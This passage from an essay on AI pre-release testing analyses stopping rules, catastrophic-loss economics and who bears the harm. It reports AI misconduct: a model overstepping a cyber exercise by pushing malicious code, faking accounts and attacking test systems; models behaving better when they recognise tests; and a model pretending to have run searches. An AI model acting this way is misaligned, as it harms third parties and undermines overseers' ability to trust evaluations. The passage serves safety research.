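The developer can check the result after every session. An ordinary 95 per cent limit doesn't allow this because it holds only for a number of trials chosen in advance. A developer who recalculates it daily gets many chances to stop testing because of a fluke.

With no new failures, the gambler would reach the target in 32 sessions, close to the 30 that the 3/p rule gives. Li and colleagues tried a more refined version, which mixes different stakes and starting times, on records of real sessions with AI coding agents. It needed 3,045 sessions on average, because the failures fell into 538 categories and rare ones kept appearing. Checking every session thoroughly takes a lot of resources, so they also tried an automated marker that needs fewer, with occasional audits. That cut thorough checks to 896 but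 raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

Unlike the stopping formula, the rule lets a developer use measurements to decide whether to continue testing. But a one-in-ten chance of an unseen failure is a loose standard, and the method counts trivial and disastrous failures equally. It also assumes that the test sessions resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and that somebody can recognise a failure when it happens.

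Published results often fail to meet the basic conditions for this kind of reasoning. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined cases in which developers reported zero or nearly zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. Neither count can be treated as a number of independent trials, and a reported 0 per cent is even harder to interpret when no count is given.

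### Faults the tests cannot reach

The stopping formula also assumes that the tests can eventually find everything. Let r be the share of the expected loss that they can reach. The total becomes:

Total expected loss = rA·e^(−kt) + (1 − r)A + ct

The best stopping time is now ln(rkA/c)/k. The table uses the base example, with A = $10 million, k = 0.05 and c = $0.1 million a day.

| Share of the risk within reach | Best stopping time | Expected loss left | Total, with delay |
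|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 days | $2.0 million | $5.2 million |
| 80% | 28 days | $4.0 million | $6.8 million |
| 50% | 18 days | $7.0 million | $8.8 million |
| 20% | 0 days | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |

If tests can reach only 80 per cent of the risk, the company should stop testing four days sooner, and the remaining expected loss is twice as large. The stopping day changes because the unreachable faults are now part of the original $10 million, which leaves less for the tests to find. It did not change when those faults were added to the $10 million.

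The rule can prescribe less testing for a more dangerous product. Suppose a product has an expected loss of $12 million, half of which testing can't reduce. Under the rule, the company should test it for 22 days and release it with $8 million of expected loss remaining. A safer product, with an expected loss of $10 million that testing can reduce in full, should get 32 days of testing and be released with $2 million remaining.

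This follows because the rule values a day of testing by the loss it removes, not by the loss that remains. The advice is correct for those particular tests, since running them for another month will not find a fault they can't detect. As before, the stopping day does not settle whether to release the product, and a company in this position needs a different kind of test.

The company may not know whether its tests reach all of the risk or only half of it. In both cases, its testers find fewer faults each day as testing goes on, so finding few faults in the final week doesn't show how much of the risk the tests reach.

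### Better tests

A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can replace many repetitions of a weaker test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should shift the belief that a model is dangerous. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model would fail on 1 per cent of such prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 per cent, a clean run divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nearly 14. If the rates are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the same clean run cuts the odds by less than a quarter.

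Suppose instead that a team of skilled attackers would break 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at the rarer failure rates. The attackers' success rate alone is a poor measure of their usefulness, because if they broke 90 per cent of both kinds of model, we would learn nothing from their failure about which kind they had faced. Kaur's rates for the attackers are illustrative, and the real ones would be hard to determine for a catastrophic ability.

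OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, a method for making tests more like real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes information that identifies the user, and has the new model rewrite the last reply without seeing the original. Automated graders then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to see whether the simulation correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

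*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested its simulation method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 per cent), while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted 7 (54 per cent). The simulation's forecasts of how often each misbehaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

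Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, and this happened 21 times more often than the simulation had predicted. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, which engineers can probably reduce. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better than that assumption when behaviour changed substantially, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release.

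OpenAI can now test more thoroughly for common misbehaviour by simulating more conversations, without writing new tests by hand. But it doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that depends on a new ability may never appear, however many conversations OpenAI simulates, because the older conversations the simulations are based on contain no requests that would trigger it.

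Extra hours of testing do find faults in safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly 40-fold, according to the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. An hour of testing would have exposed the older model's weakness but would probably find nothing in the newer one, so testers need more time to learn as much as they did before.

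### When a model recognises a test

The main reason to doubt that more testing helps is evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognizes that it is being tested or might be. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes this, it will pass a long evaluation as easily as a short one.

Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the conventional tests as tests, often because of signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. The similar rates for real and simulated conversations are encouraging for Deployment Simulation, although a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

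Models also consider unprompted whether they are being tested. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96 per cent of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can consider this and still behave as it would outside a test, so the figure doesn't measure how much of its good behaviour was due to suspecting a test.

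In 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The share for three earlier Claude models was between 32 and 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company did little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

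In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Some prompts began with a sentence mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell from 57 per cent of runs to 53 per cent, and Fable 5.2's fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

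If a model showed a dangerous behaviour only a fifth as often in tests, testers would need about five times as many runs to see it, so more time would still help. If the model suppressed the behaviour completely whenever it suspected a test, more testing would not reduce that part of the risk, and the rule would prescribe less testing for a model that had learned to hide its faults. Developers could make this problem worse by retraining a model each time it misbehaves in a test, because this may partly teach it to recognise tests.

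### Tests that cause harm

Boehm's curve leaves out the risks of testing itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. That same month, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm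 resulted.

In another AISI cyber test, a misconfiguration made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. AISI reports that the attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Harm during testing adds to the cost of each day. If the expected cost of that harm in the base example is $0.1 million a day, the same as the cost of delay, a day of testing costs twice as much, the best stopping time falls from 32 days to 18, and the expected loss left at release doubles to $4 million. Taken literally, the formula implies that the company should release a model sooner because it is dangerous to test. That is absurd if the model could cause the same kinds of harm to many more people once it was in use. The sensible response is to make testing safer. AISI has since strengthened the isolation and monitoring of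 its tests and stopped allowing internet access by default.

Isolating a test makes the setting more artificial, so a model can more easily recognise it as a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

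Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Running the same exercise more times would not settle that disagreement.

OpenAI has tried to make testing realistic while keeping the agent away from live systems, where it could do damage. It took about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents and used a second model to simulate the tools and outside systems the agent would have used. The second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past responses from the same tools and read-only versions of network services. A third model, used to tell real sessions from simulated ones,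 identified the simulated session as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

### When more time is worth having

More testing time helps when a failure happens often enough to appear in tests, the tests resemble real use, and testers can recognise the failure. This is mostly true of ordinary misbehaviour in chat and known ways round safeguards. For example, a tester with three days would probably miss a jailbreak that takes a week to find. For these failures, the curve is a reasonable guide, and a developer can often use more computing power or more testers instead of more days.

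Finding very rare failures, abilities that nobody thought to test and behaviour that a model hides requires better testing methods, not more time with the same tests. If the tests in the base example cover 80 per cent of the risk, running them for 15 days beyond the best stopping time raises the total expected loss from $6.8 million to $7.2 million. A new test that covered the other 20 per cent would lower the expected loss to $5.2 million. The company could delay all its testing by up to 15 days to build that test and still have a lower expected loss than it would without it. The expected loss would be lower still if the company had built the test before the model was ready.

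To find out which constraint it faces, a developer can plant faults and see whether its testers find them. For example, it might train a copy of the model to sabotage a certain kind of code, without telling the testers. If they find 80 out of 100 planted faults, the tests probably catch between 71 and 87 per cent of faults like those. If they find 8 out of 10, the range is 44 to 97 per cent, which is too wide to be much use. Both estimates are likely to overstate how much the tests catch, because the planted faults include only those somebody thought of. If the testers miss most of the planted faults, the developer should change the tests before it adds testing time.

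## Does minimising expected loss work when harm is irreversible or unbounded?

Boehm's rule multiplies the probability of a loss by its size, so using it requires an estimate of the size. Boehm's clients could usually make one, because the most they stood to lose was a satellite, a contract or a market. A frontier model might help somebody start a pandemic or might escape human control. Nobody can confidently estimate how large the loss would be, and it might be permanent.

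Unbounded harm and irreversible harm are separate problems. If a loss has no upper bound, its expected value may be infinite, and then the developer has no minimum to find. An irreversible loss of known size still has a finite expected value, but the usual mistake is to leave something out of the calculation, such as what the developer could have learned by waiting.

### A trillion-dollar loss

Suppose a frontier model, released untested, has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, so the expected loss, A, is $1 billion. As before, each day of testing removes 5 per cent of the remaining expected loss. The cost of each day's delay, c, is $10 million. The best test period is 32 days, the same as for the earlier product with an expected loss of $10 million, because A and c are both 100 times larger.

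| Size of the loss | Expected loss if untested | Best test period | Chance of the loss at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 32 days | 1 in 5,000 |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | 78 days | 1 in 50,000 |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | 124 days | 1 in 500,000 |
| $10,000 trillion | $10 trillion | 216 days | 1 in 50 million |

Each tenfold rise in the loss adds 46 days. A loss of $100 trillion is roughly a year of the world's output. The last row estimates the loss if everyone alive died. The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) values a human life at very roughly a hundred times one person's annual consumption. For everyone alive, that is a hundred years of world consumption, or about $10,000 trillion.

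The rule prescribes seven months of testing to guard against human extinction, which is perhaps implausibly little. The periods are short because the formula assumes that testing stays equally productive until the chance of disaster is 1 in 50 million, and no evaluation of a frontier model could come close to showing a chance that low. If testing becomes less productive over time, as in the earlier formula, A/(1 + kt), the best test period is 427 days for the $100 trillion loss and about 12 years for the largest one. Large finite losses therefore give manageable test periods only if the tests keep finding faults at a steady rate.

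Misjudging the size of the loss also costs more here. A developer that puts the loss at $1 trillion when it is really $100 trillion stops testing after 32 days, with a total expected loss of $20.3 billion. With the right figure, it would have tested for 124 days and had a total expected loss of $1.4 billion.

### When there is no largest loss

A real model could cause losses of many sizes. Suppose the chance of a $1 trillion loss is 0.1 per cent and each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely. Each size then adds $1 billion to the expected loss. A developer that ignores losses above $1 trillion would test for 32 days. Including the $10 trillion loss raises the period to 46 days, the $100 trillion loss raises it to 54, and the $1,000 trillion loss raises it to 60. Each larger loss adds fewer days than the one before, but the testing period still grows without limit as more are included.

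If there is no largest loss, A is infinite. One more day of testing always removes an infinite expected loss for $10 million, so the developer should never stop testing. The formula also can't rank lengths of testing, since 30 days and 300 days both leave an infinite expected loss.

Now suppose each tenfold larger loss is a twentieth as likely. The successive sizes add $1 billion, $0.5 billion, $0.25 billion and so on to the expected loss, for a total that never exceeds $2 billion, and the best test period settles at 46 days. There is still no largest loss, but the calculation works because the probabilities fall faster than the losses grow. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

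So a developer would need to know whether a catastrophe ten times larger is a tenth or a twentieth as likely. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate this.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman argued that limited data alone tends to produce fat tails. He was writing about climate change, but the argument is more general. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 per cent and above 20°C at about 1 per cent, and stressed how crude those figures were.

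Weitzman asked how much consumption a society would give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. The poorer the future turns out to be, the more that unit is worth. Economists often describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, and Weitzman took 2 as a plausible value. At that value, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

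If consumption growth follows a bell curve whose spread we know, very deep falls are so unlikely that the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But we have to estimate the spread from past observations, and the true spread might be larger than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a distribution with nearly the same middle but fatter tails. Further out along the bad tail, the probability falls like a power of the distance, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite and society would give up an unlimited amount for the extra unit. More observations move the point where this happens further out, but no finite number of them removes it.

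Nobody would pay an unlimited amount, so Weitzman put a floor under consumption, at the level where people die. He tied the floor to the value that a society places on its own survival. The floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption if that value is 100 times consumption per person, and about 0.1 per cent if it is 1,000 times. Under the dismal theorem, the amount society would pay for the extra unit rises without limit as the value of survival does. The floor makes this amount finite, but the amount then depends heavily on the value of survival, which nobody knows.

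Weitzman thought the only legitimate way to avoid this problem was to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. Without it, he thought analysts should give more weight to vague probabilities of extreme harm, though they usually give them less. An AI developer does what he warned against when it leaves loss of control out of its estimate because the figures are too speculative.

### Nordhaus's reply

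William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted that analysts should choose their probability distributions more carefully. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet.

Expected loss can be infinite if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that society would then have to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of impact, even if it were one in a number with a million zeros. Societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when preventing them is ruinously expensive, so the loss must be very large but finite.

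The theorem also needs a fat enough tail, and Nordhaus looked for one in the output of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15 per cent over ten years in 11 per cent of the observations, and by more than half in about 1 per cent. He calculated that with a tail like this, the theorem would apply only if the coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, twice Weitzman's figure. This is weak evidence about AI, because the countries in the sample could trade with neighbours that were still functioning, and the data can't include a catastrophe that nobody survived to record.

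Nordhaus's more useful point for a developer is that a best policy can exist even when the expected loss is infinite. In his example, a planner sets the minimum distance between buildings and a fault line. The planner might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and choose 100 metres, then repeat the calculation, including rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the extreme cases don't matter to the decision. If it rises to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres without settling, there is no best distance. An asteroid may carry an infinite expected loss and still not affect what anyone should do if nobody can deflect it.

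A developer can run the same check on its test period by including larger and larger losses and seeing whether the period settles. In the examples above, it settled at 46 days when each tenfold larger loss was a twentieth as likely, but never settled when each was a tenth as likely. A catastrophe that testing can't prevent is like the asteroid that can't be deflected. It is a reason to withhold or change the model, but not to run the same tests for longer.

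In a later exchange, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. Nordhaus's views on those ideas were not very different. He agreed that extreme events are sometimes very important, and he named "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids as a possibility that deserves attention.

For AI, Nordhaus seems right that the loss is finite, since humanity can lose everything only once. But Weitzman's complaint still applies, because people disagree enormously about how to value that loss, especially if they count future generations. If two people's valuations differ by a factor of a million, the test periods they want will differ by 276 days, even if testing stays as productive as the formula assumes.

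### The value of waiting

A permanent harm raises a different question, because the developer can still learn about it before releasing the model. Suppose a company could release a model now or in three months, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the model is safe. A safe model brings $10 billion of benefits every three months, while an unsafe one does $50 billion of harm. The table covers two three-month periods, and nobody can withdraw the model after release except in the last row.

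| Plan | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +$20 billion | −$100 billion | +$8 billion |
| Release in three months, whatever happens | +$10 billion | −$50 billion | +$4 billion |
| Wait, learn which it is, release only if safe | +$10 billion | $0 | +$9 billion |
| Release now, withdraw after three months if dangerous | +$20 billion | −$50 billion | +$13 billion |

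If the company compares only fixed plans, immediate release has the highest expected value, at $8 billion. Including the chance to learn and change its mind raises the value of waiting from $4 billion to $9 billion, which makes waiting the better choice. The extra $5 billion is the option value. Even a company that isn't unusually cautious would want it, because the example counts only expected dollars.

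Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. The OECD also credits Henry, who published on the same effect that year. It defines the value as that of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, so a developer gains nothing from waiting unless it learns something. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that the option value cannot exceed the value of the information.

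In the example, waiting three months for testing beats immediate release only if the tests catch more than 80 per cent of dangerous models. The table also shows that if the model can be withdrawn, immediate release is worth $13 billion and becomes the best plan.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". It describes laboratory testing reasonably well, but not the discovery of a fault that appears only when a million people use the model.

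Minimising expected loss still works when harm is irreversible if the developer calculates the loss for plans that include the option not to release. Boehm's reviews include that option, which the stopping formula leaves out.

### Small risks over many releases

A developer that accepts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe with each release has a 63 per cent chance of causing one within 100 releases, since 1 − 0.99^100 is about 0.63. Within 300 releases the chance is 95 per cent. Even the 1 in 5,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss that remained under the formula adds up to 18 per cent over 1,000 releases, or two decades for an industry with 50 frontier releases a year.

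This assumes that each release carries an independent risk. Suppose instead that a whole type of model has a 1 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and that the first release would reveal whether it is. The next 99 releases then add no risk, and the total stays at 1 per cent. Small updates are probably closer to this case, and large advances closer to independent risks.

The total risk also stays low if safety improves quickly enough. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with each release, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. Gan's model of risk ceilings relied on a similar effect, in which safety research lowers the danger of every later system.

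A catastrophe that ends everything also destroys the benefits of all later releases. If society expects 100 more releases worth $10 billion each, losing them costs $1 trillion on top of the direct harm. A developer that assesses each release by itself will miss this, but it can correct for it by adding the $1 trillion to the loss. At a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, that raises A by $1 billion.

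A harder objection is that, even after that correction, minimising expected loss can make ruin almost certain. Suppose a bet has an even chance of tripling everything we have or losing it all. Each round raises the expected total by half, so someone who cares only about the expected total always plays again. After ten rounds, the expected total is about 58 times the starting amount, but the chance that anything is left is 1 in 1,024.

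### How much risk growth is worth

Whether to keep using AI that could cause extinction depends on how much we value becoming richer. Jones (2024) examined this choice in *The AI Dilemma*. According to a summary of a talk he gave at the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), a planner in his simple model chooses once how intensively to use AI, which we can think of as the number of years it is used. More use raises both consumption and the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption.

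Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. The result of minimising expected loss then depends almost entirely on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

| Attitude to extra wealth | Best number of years | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
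|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is equally welcome (coefficient of 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Each doubling is worth half as much as the last (coefficient of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |

If the coefficient is 2, utility is bounded, so beyond some point no amount of growth can compensate people for a further risk of death. Utility is unbounded with a coefficient of 1, and the planner then accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Unbounded benefits can therefore distort the calculation much as unbounded harms can.

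The planner in this version knows the risk and decides once, so it would learn nothing by waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, extends the model by adding the option to pause. Its author found an error in the code in August 2025, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) focuses on how a planner learns about the risk of a new technology. In the model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. Some sectors that switch can't go back. As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that the new technology is safe, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched.

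It is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where the harm would be smallest and speeding up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. The harm is one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 per cent to 2.6, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8.

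In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, when the potential damage is large, the more promising technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more harm in a disaster, and fast growth makes the loss from a short delay small compared with the long-run gain. Boehm's curve usually implies that a more valuable product should ship sooner, because delaying it loses more. The results differ because Acemoglu and Lensman let the damage grow along with the value. When they assumed damages smaller than the technology's output, faster growth led to faster adoption.

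The figures of 40 and 60 years are no guide to how many weeks of testing a model needs. The parameters are rough, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that society learns at the same rate with or without adoption.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changed that assumption. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Suppose the benefit is 1 per period, the damage is 5 if AI is harmful, and the two periods count equally. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. If adoption reveals the harm and the planner can reverse it, the limit rises to about 33 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the first period loses 0.5 on average, but the second gains 0.7 because the planner continues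 only if AI is safe.

The table compares his results for the first period with those for a planner who can't learn. An optimist is a planner who expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

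Testing before release is closer to laboratory learning and staged release is closer to learning from use, so Gans's results support a long wait mainly for harms that are permanent and that a laboratory can detect. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reached a compatible policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a trial in a restricted setting. If it requires a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release the model or withdraw it.

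*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a firm can expand its technology but never shrink it. The firm gains more than society if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. The paper proves that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. Under this policy, the regulator sets a maximum scale for each date and revises the later limits as its own evidence comes in. The firm may expand more slowly than the limits allow. If it does, society would also want it to hold back, because the firm is more willing than society to take the risk.

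Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why the limit has to be firm. It considers a developer that grows a little more confident each day that nothing goes wrong. The developer may keep going long after a regulator with the same information would have stopped. If the regulator relies on a simple tax instead of a hard cap, the worst-case loss can be unbounded.

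To set a cap of this kind, the regulator still has to estimate risk. It must work out how far it would go itself, given what it knows, and that depends partly on the probability and size of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

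### What delay can destroy

Delaying a release can also do permanent damage. The OECD notes that the benefits lost and the costs incurred under a policy may both be irreversible. A patient who dies while developers test a model can't benefit from a treatment the model later helps find.

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 164,000 a day. Suppose that a new model would lead to medicine that prevents 1 per cent of those deaths, and that each day of delay in releasing the model delays the medicine by a day. Thirty days of testing would then lead to about 49,000 deaths that the medicine would have prevented. The testing would still save more lives than that, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 160,000, so anyone who thinks it lowers that chance by even a small fraction of a per cent should still want the delay. For a model with no plausible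 route to a mass catastrophe, the 49,000 deaths would be a strong argument for releasing it sooner. Both conclusions depend on the 1 per cent figure, which is only an illustration, and a restricted release to medical researchers might prevent many of the deaths.

Delaying release for more testing may also cost a developer its lead to a less careful rival. Suppose a month of testing would cut the chance that the developer's model causes a catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to 0.02 per cent, but would create a 10 per cent chance that a rival takes the lead with a model that carries a 1 per cent risk. If only the leader's model matters, testing raises the overall risk from 0.1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. With these figures, the delay reduces risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 8 per cent.

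This argument is valid, but every developer can make it about the others. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, all three will shorten their tests, and the world will be less safe than if they had all waited. The developer making the argument is also a poor judge of how careless its rivals are. A test period that applies to every competitor avoids most of the problem, though it can't bind a rival in a country that doesn't adopt it.

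Stagnation may also be dangerous. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) counts a monthly risk from operating a model, and slower progress prolongs exposure to that risk. The paper also cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can lower total risk when stagnation isn't safe.

The stopping formula can include these costs in c. But a constant daily cost describes the loss of a lead poorly, because a company may lose nothing for six weeks and then lose its lead in a day.

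### When to keep, cap or replace the rule

For most updates, a developer can use Boehm's rule unchanged, because the likely harms are outages, bad advice and ordinary fraud, and the developer can withdraw the model. As the calculation includes larger and larger losses, the test period soon stops changing. The rule works even for permanent harm if the tests can detect the harm, its size has a credible bound, and the calculation includes the option to withhold the model.

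If developers will risk permanent catastrophe many times, the rule needs a cap on the total probability of catastrophe across all releases, since a limit that looks strict for one release may be loose for a hundred. Keeping the total below 1 per cent over 100 releases means limiting the chance to about 1 in 10,000 for each. For the $1 trillion loss, that extends the test period from 32 days to 46 and raises the total expected loss by about $39 million, or 7 per cent. For the $10 trillion loss, the cap changes nothing because the rule already requires a lower probability. A cap is therefore most useful when the developer has underestimated the loss, and it costs little when the estimate was right.

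When the test period never settles, or when the tests can't detect the catastrophe at all, the developer needs a different rule. It can compare the probability of catastrophe under each option, including waiting, and choose the lowest. In the example of the rival, the developer compared 0.1 with 0.12 per cent and didn't have to put a value on the catastrophe. Applied strictly, though, this rule would justify any expense for the slightest reduction in risk, which is the fault Nordhaus found in the asteroid case. Somebody has to decide what difference in probability is small enough to ignore, and the developer can then use cost to choose among the options that remain.

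## Whose losses count, and who decides how much testing is enough?

A developer with perfect estimates of probability could still test too little, because most of the harm might fall on people outside the company. In Boehm's testing example, defects and a late launch both count as lost profit. That works reasonably well for ordinary commercial software, since customers who suffer from a defect can stop buying, but an epidemic that began with one person's chatbot could kill people who were never customers. People who agree on a model's risk may therefore disagree about how long to test it, depending on whose losses they count and whom they trust to count them.

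### When outsiders bear most of the harm

Take a model that, if released untested, has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss, A, is $10 billion. As before, each day of testing removes 5 per cent of what remains (k = 0.05) and each day of delay costs $10 million (c). If the developer pays the whole cost of delay but bears only a share s of the harm, its own expected loss is:

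Developer's expected loss = sA·e^(−kt) + ct

Its best stopping time is then ln(ksA/c)/k.

| Share of the harm the developer bears | Days of testing | Chance of the loss at release | Total expected loss, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 78 | 1 in 50,000 | $1.0 billion |
| A tenth | 32 | 1 in 5,000 | $2.3 billion |
| A hundredth | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | $10.0 billion |

The developer in the second row stops testing at 32 days instead of 78, which saves it $0.46 billion in delay costs but adds $1.8 billion of expected harm, nine tenths of which falls on other people. A developer that bears less than 2 per cent of the harm won't test at all, because even the first day of testing would cost the developer more than it would save.

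These shares are plausible. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so one worth $1 trillion would bear at most a tenth of a $10 trillion loss, and one worth $100 billion would bear at most a hundredth.

Delay also affects outsiders. If $8 million of the developer's daily loss is profit that moves to a rival, delay costs society only $2 million a day, and the best test period is 110 days. But customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If waiting costs them another $30 million a day, the best period falls to 51 days. A 32-day period would be best for society only if outsiders lost $90 million a day from the delay, nine times what the developer loses.

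### Who would speak for the public at the review

Boehm wanted everyone critical to a project's success to review its risks together at the start of each cycle and choose the process. He gave the example of a digital library project at the University of Southern California, where the first review approved a powerful image viewer that ran well only on Windows, although many of the library's users had Macintosh or Unix machines. The team wasted a good deal of work before replacing it. Boehm thought one representative of those users at the early reviews would have prevented this.

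He named users, customers, developers, maintainers and investors as stakeholders. He warned that shutting out users or maintainers lets one side win at the other's expense, and that both sides usually end up losing. A company therefore has a selfish reason to include its users, but much less reason to include the public, because bystanders have no purchases to withdraw.

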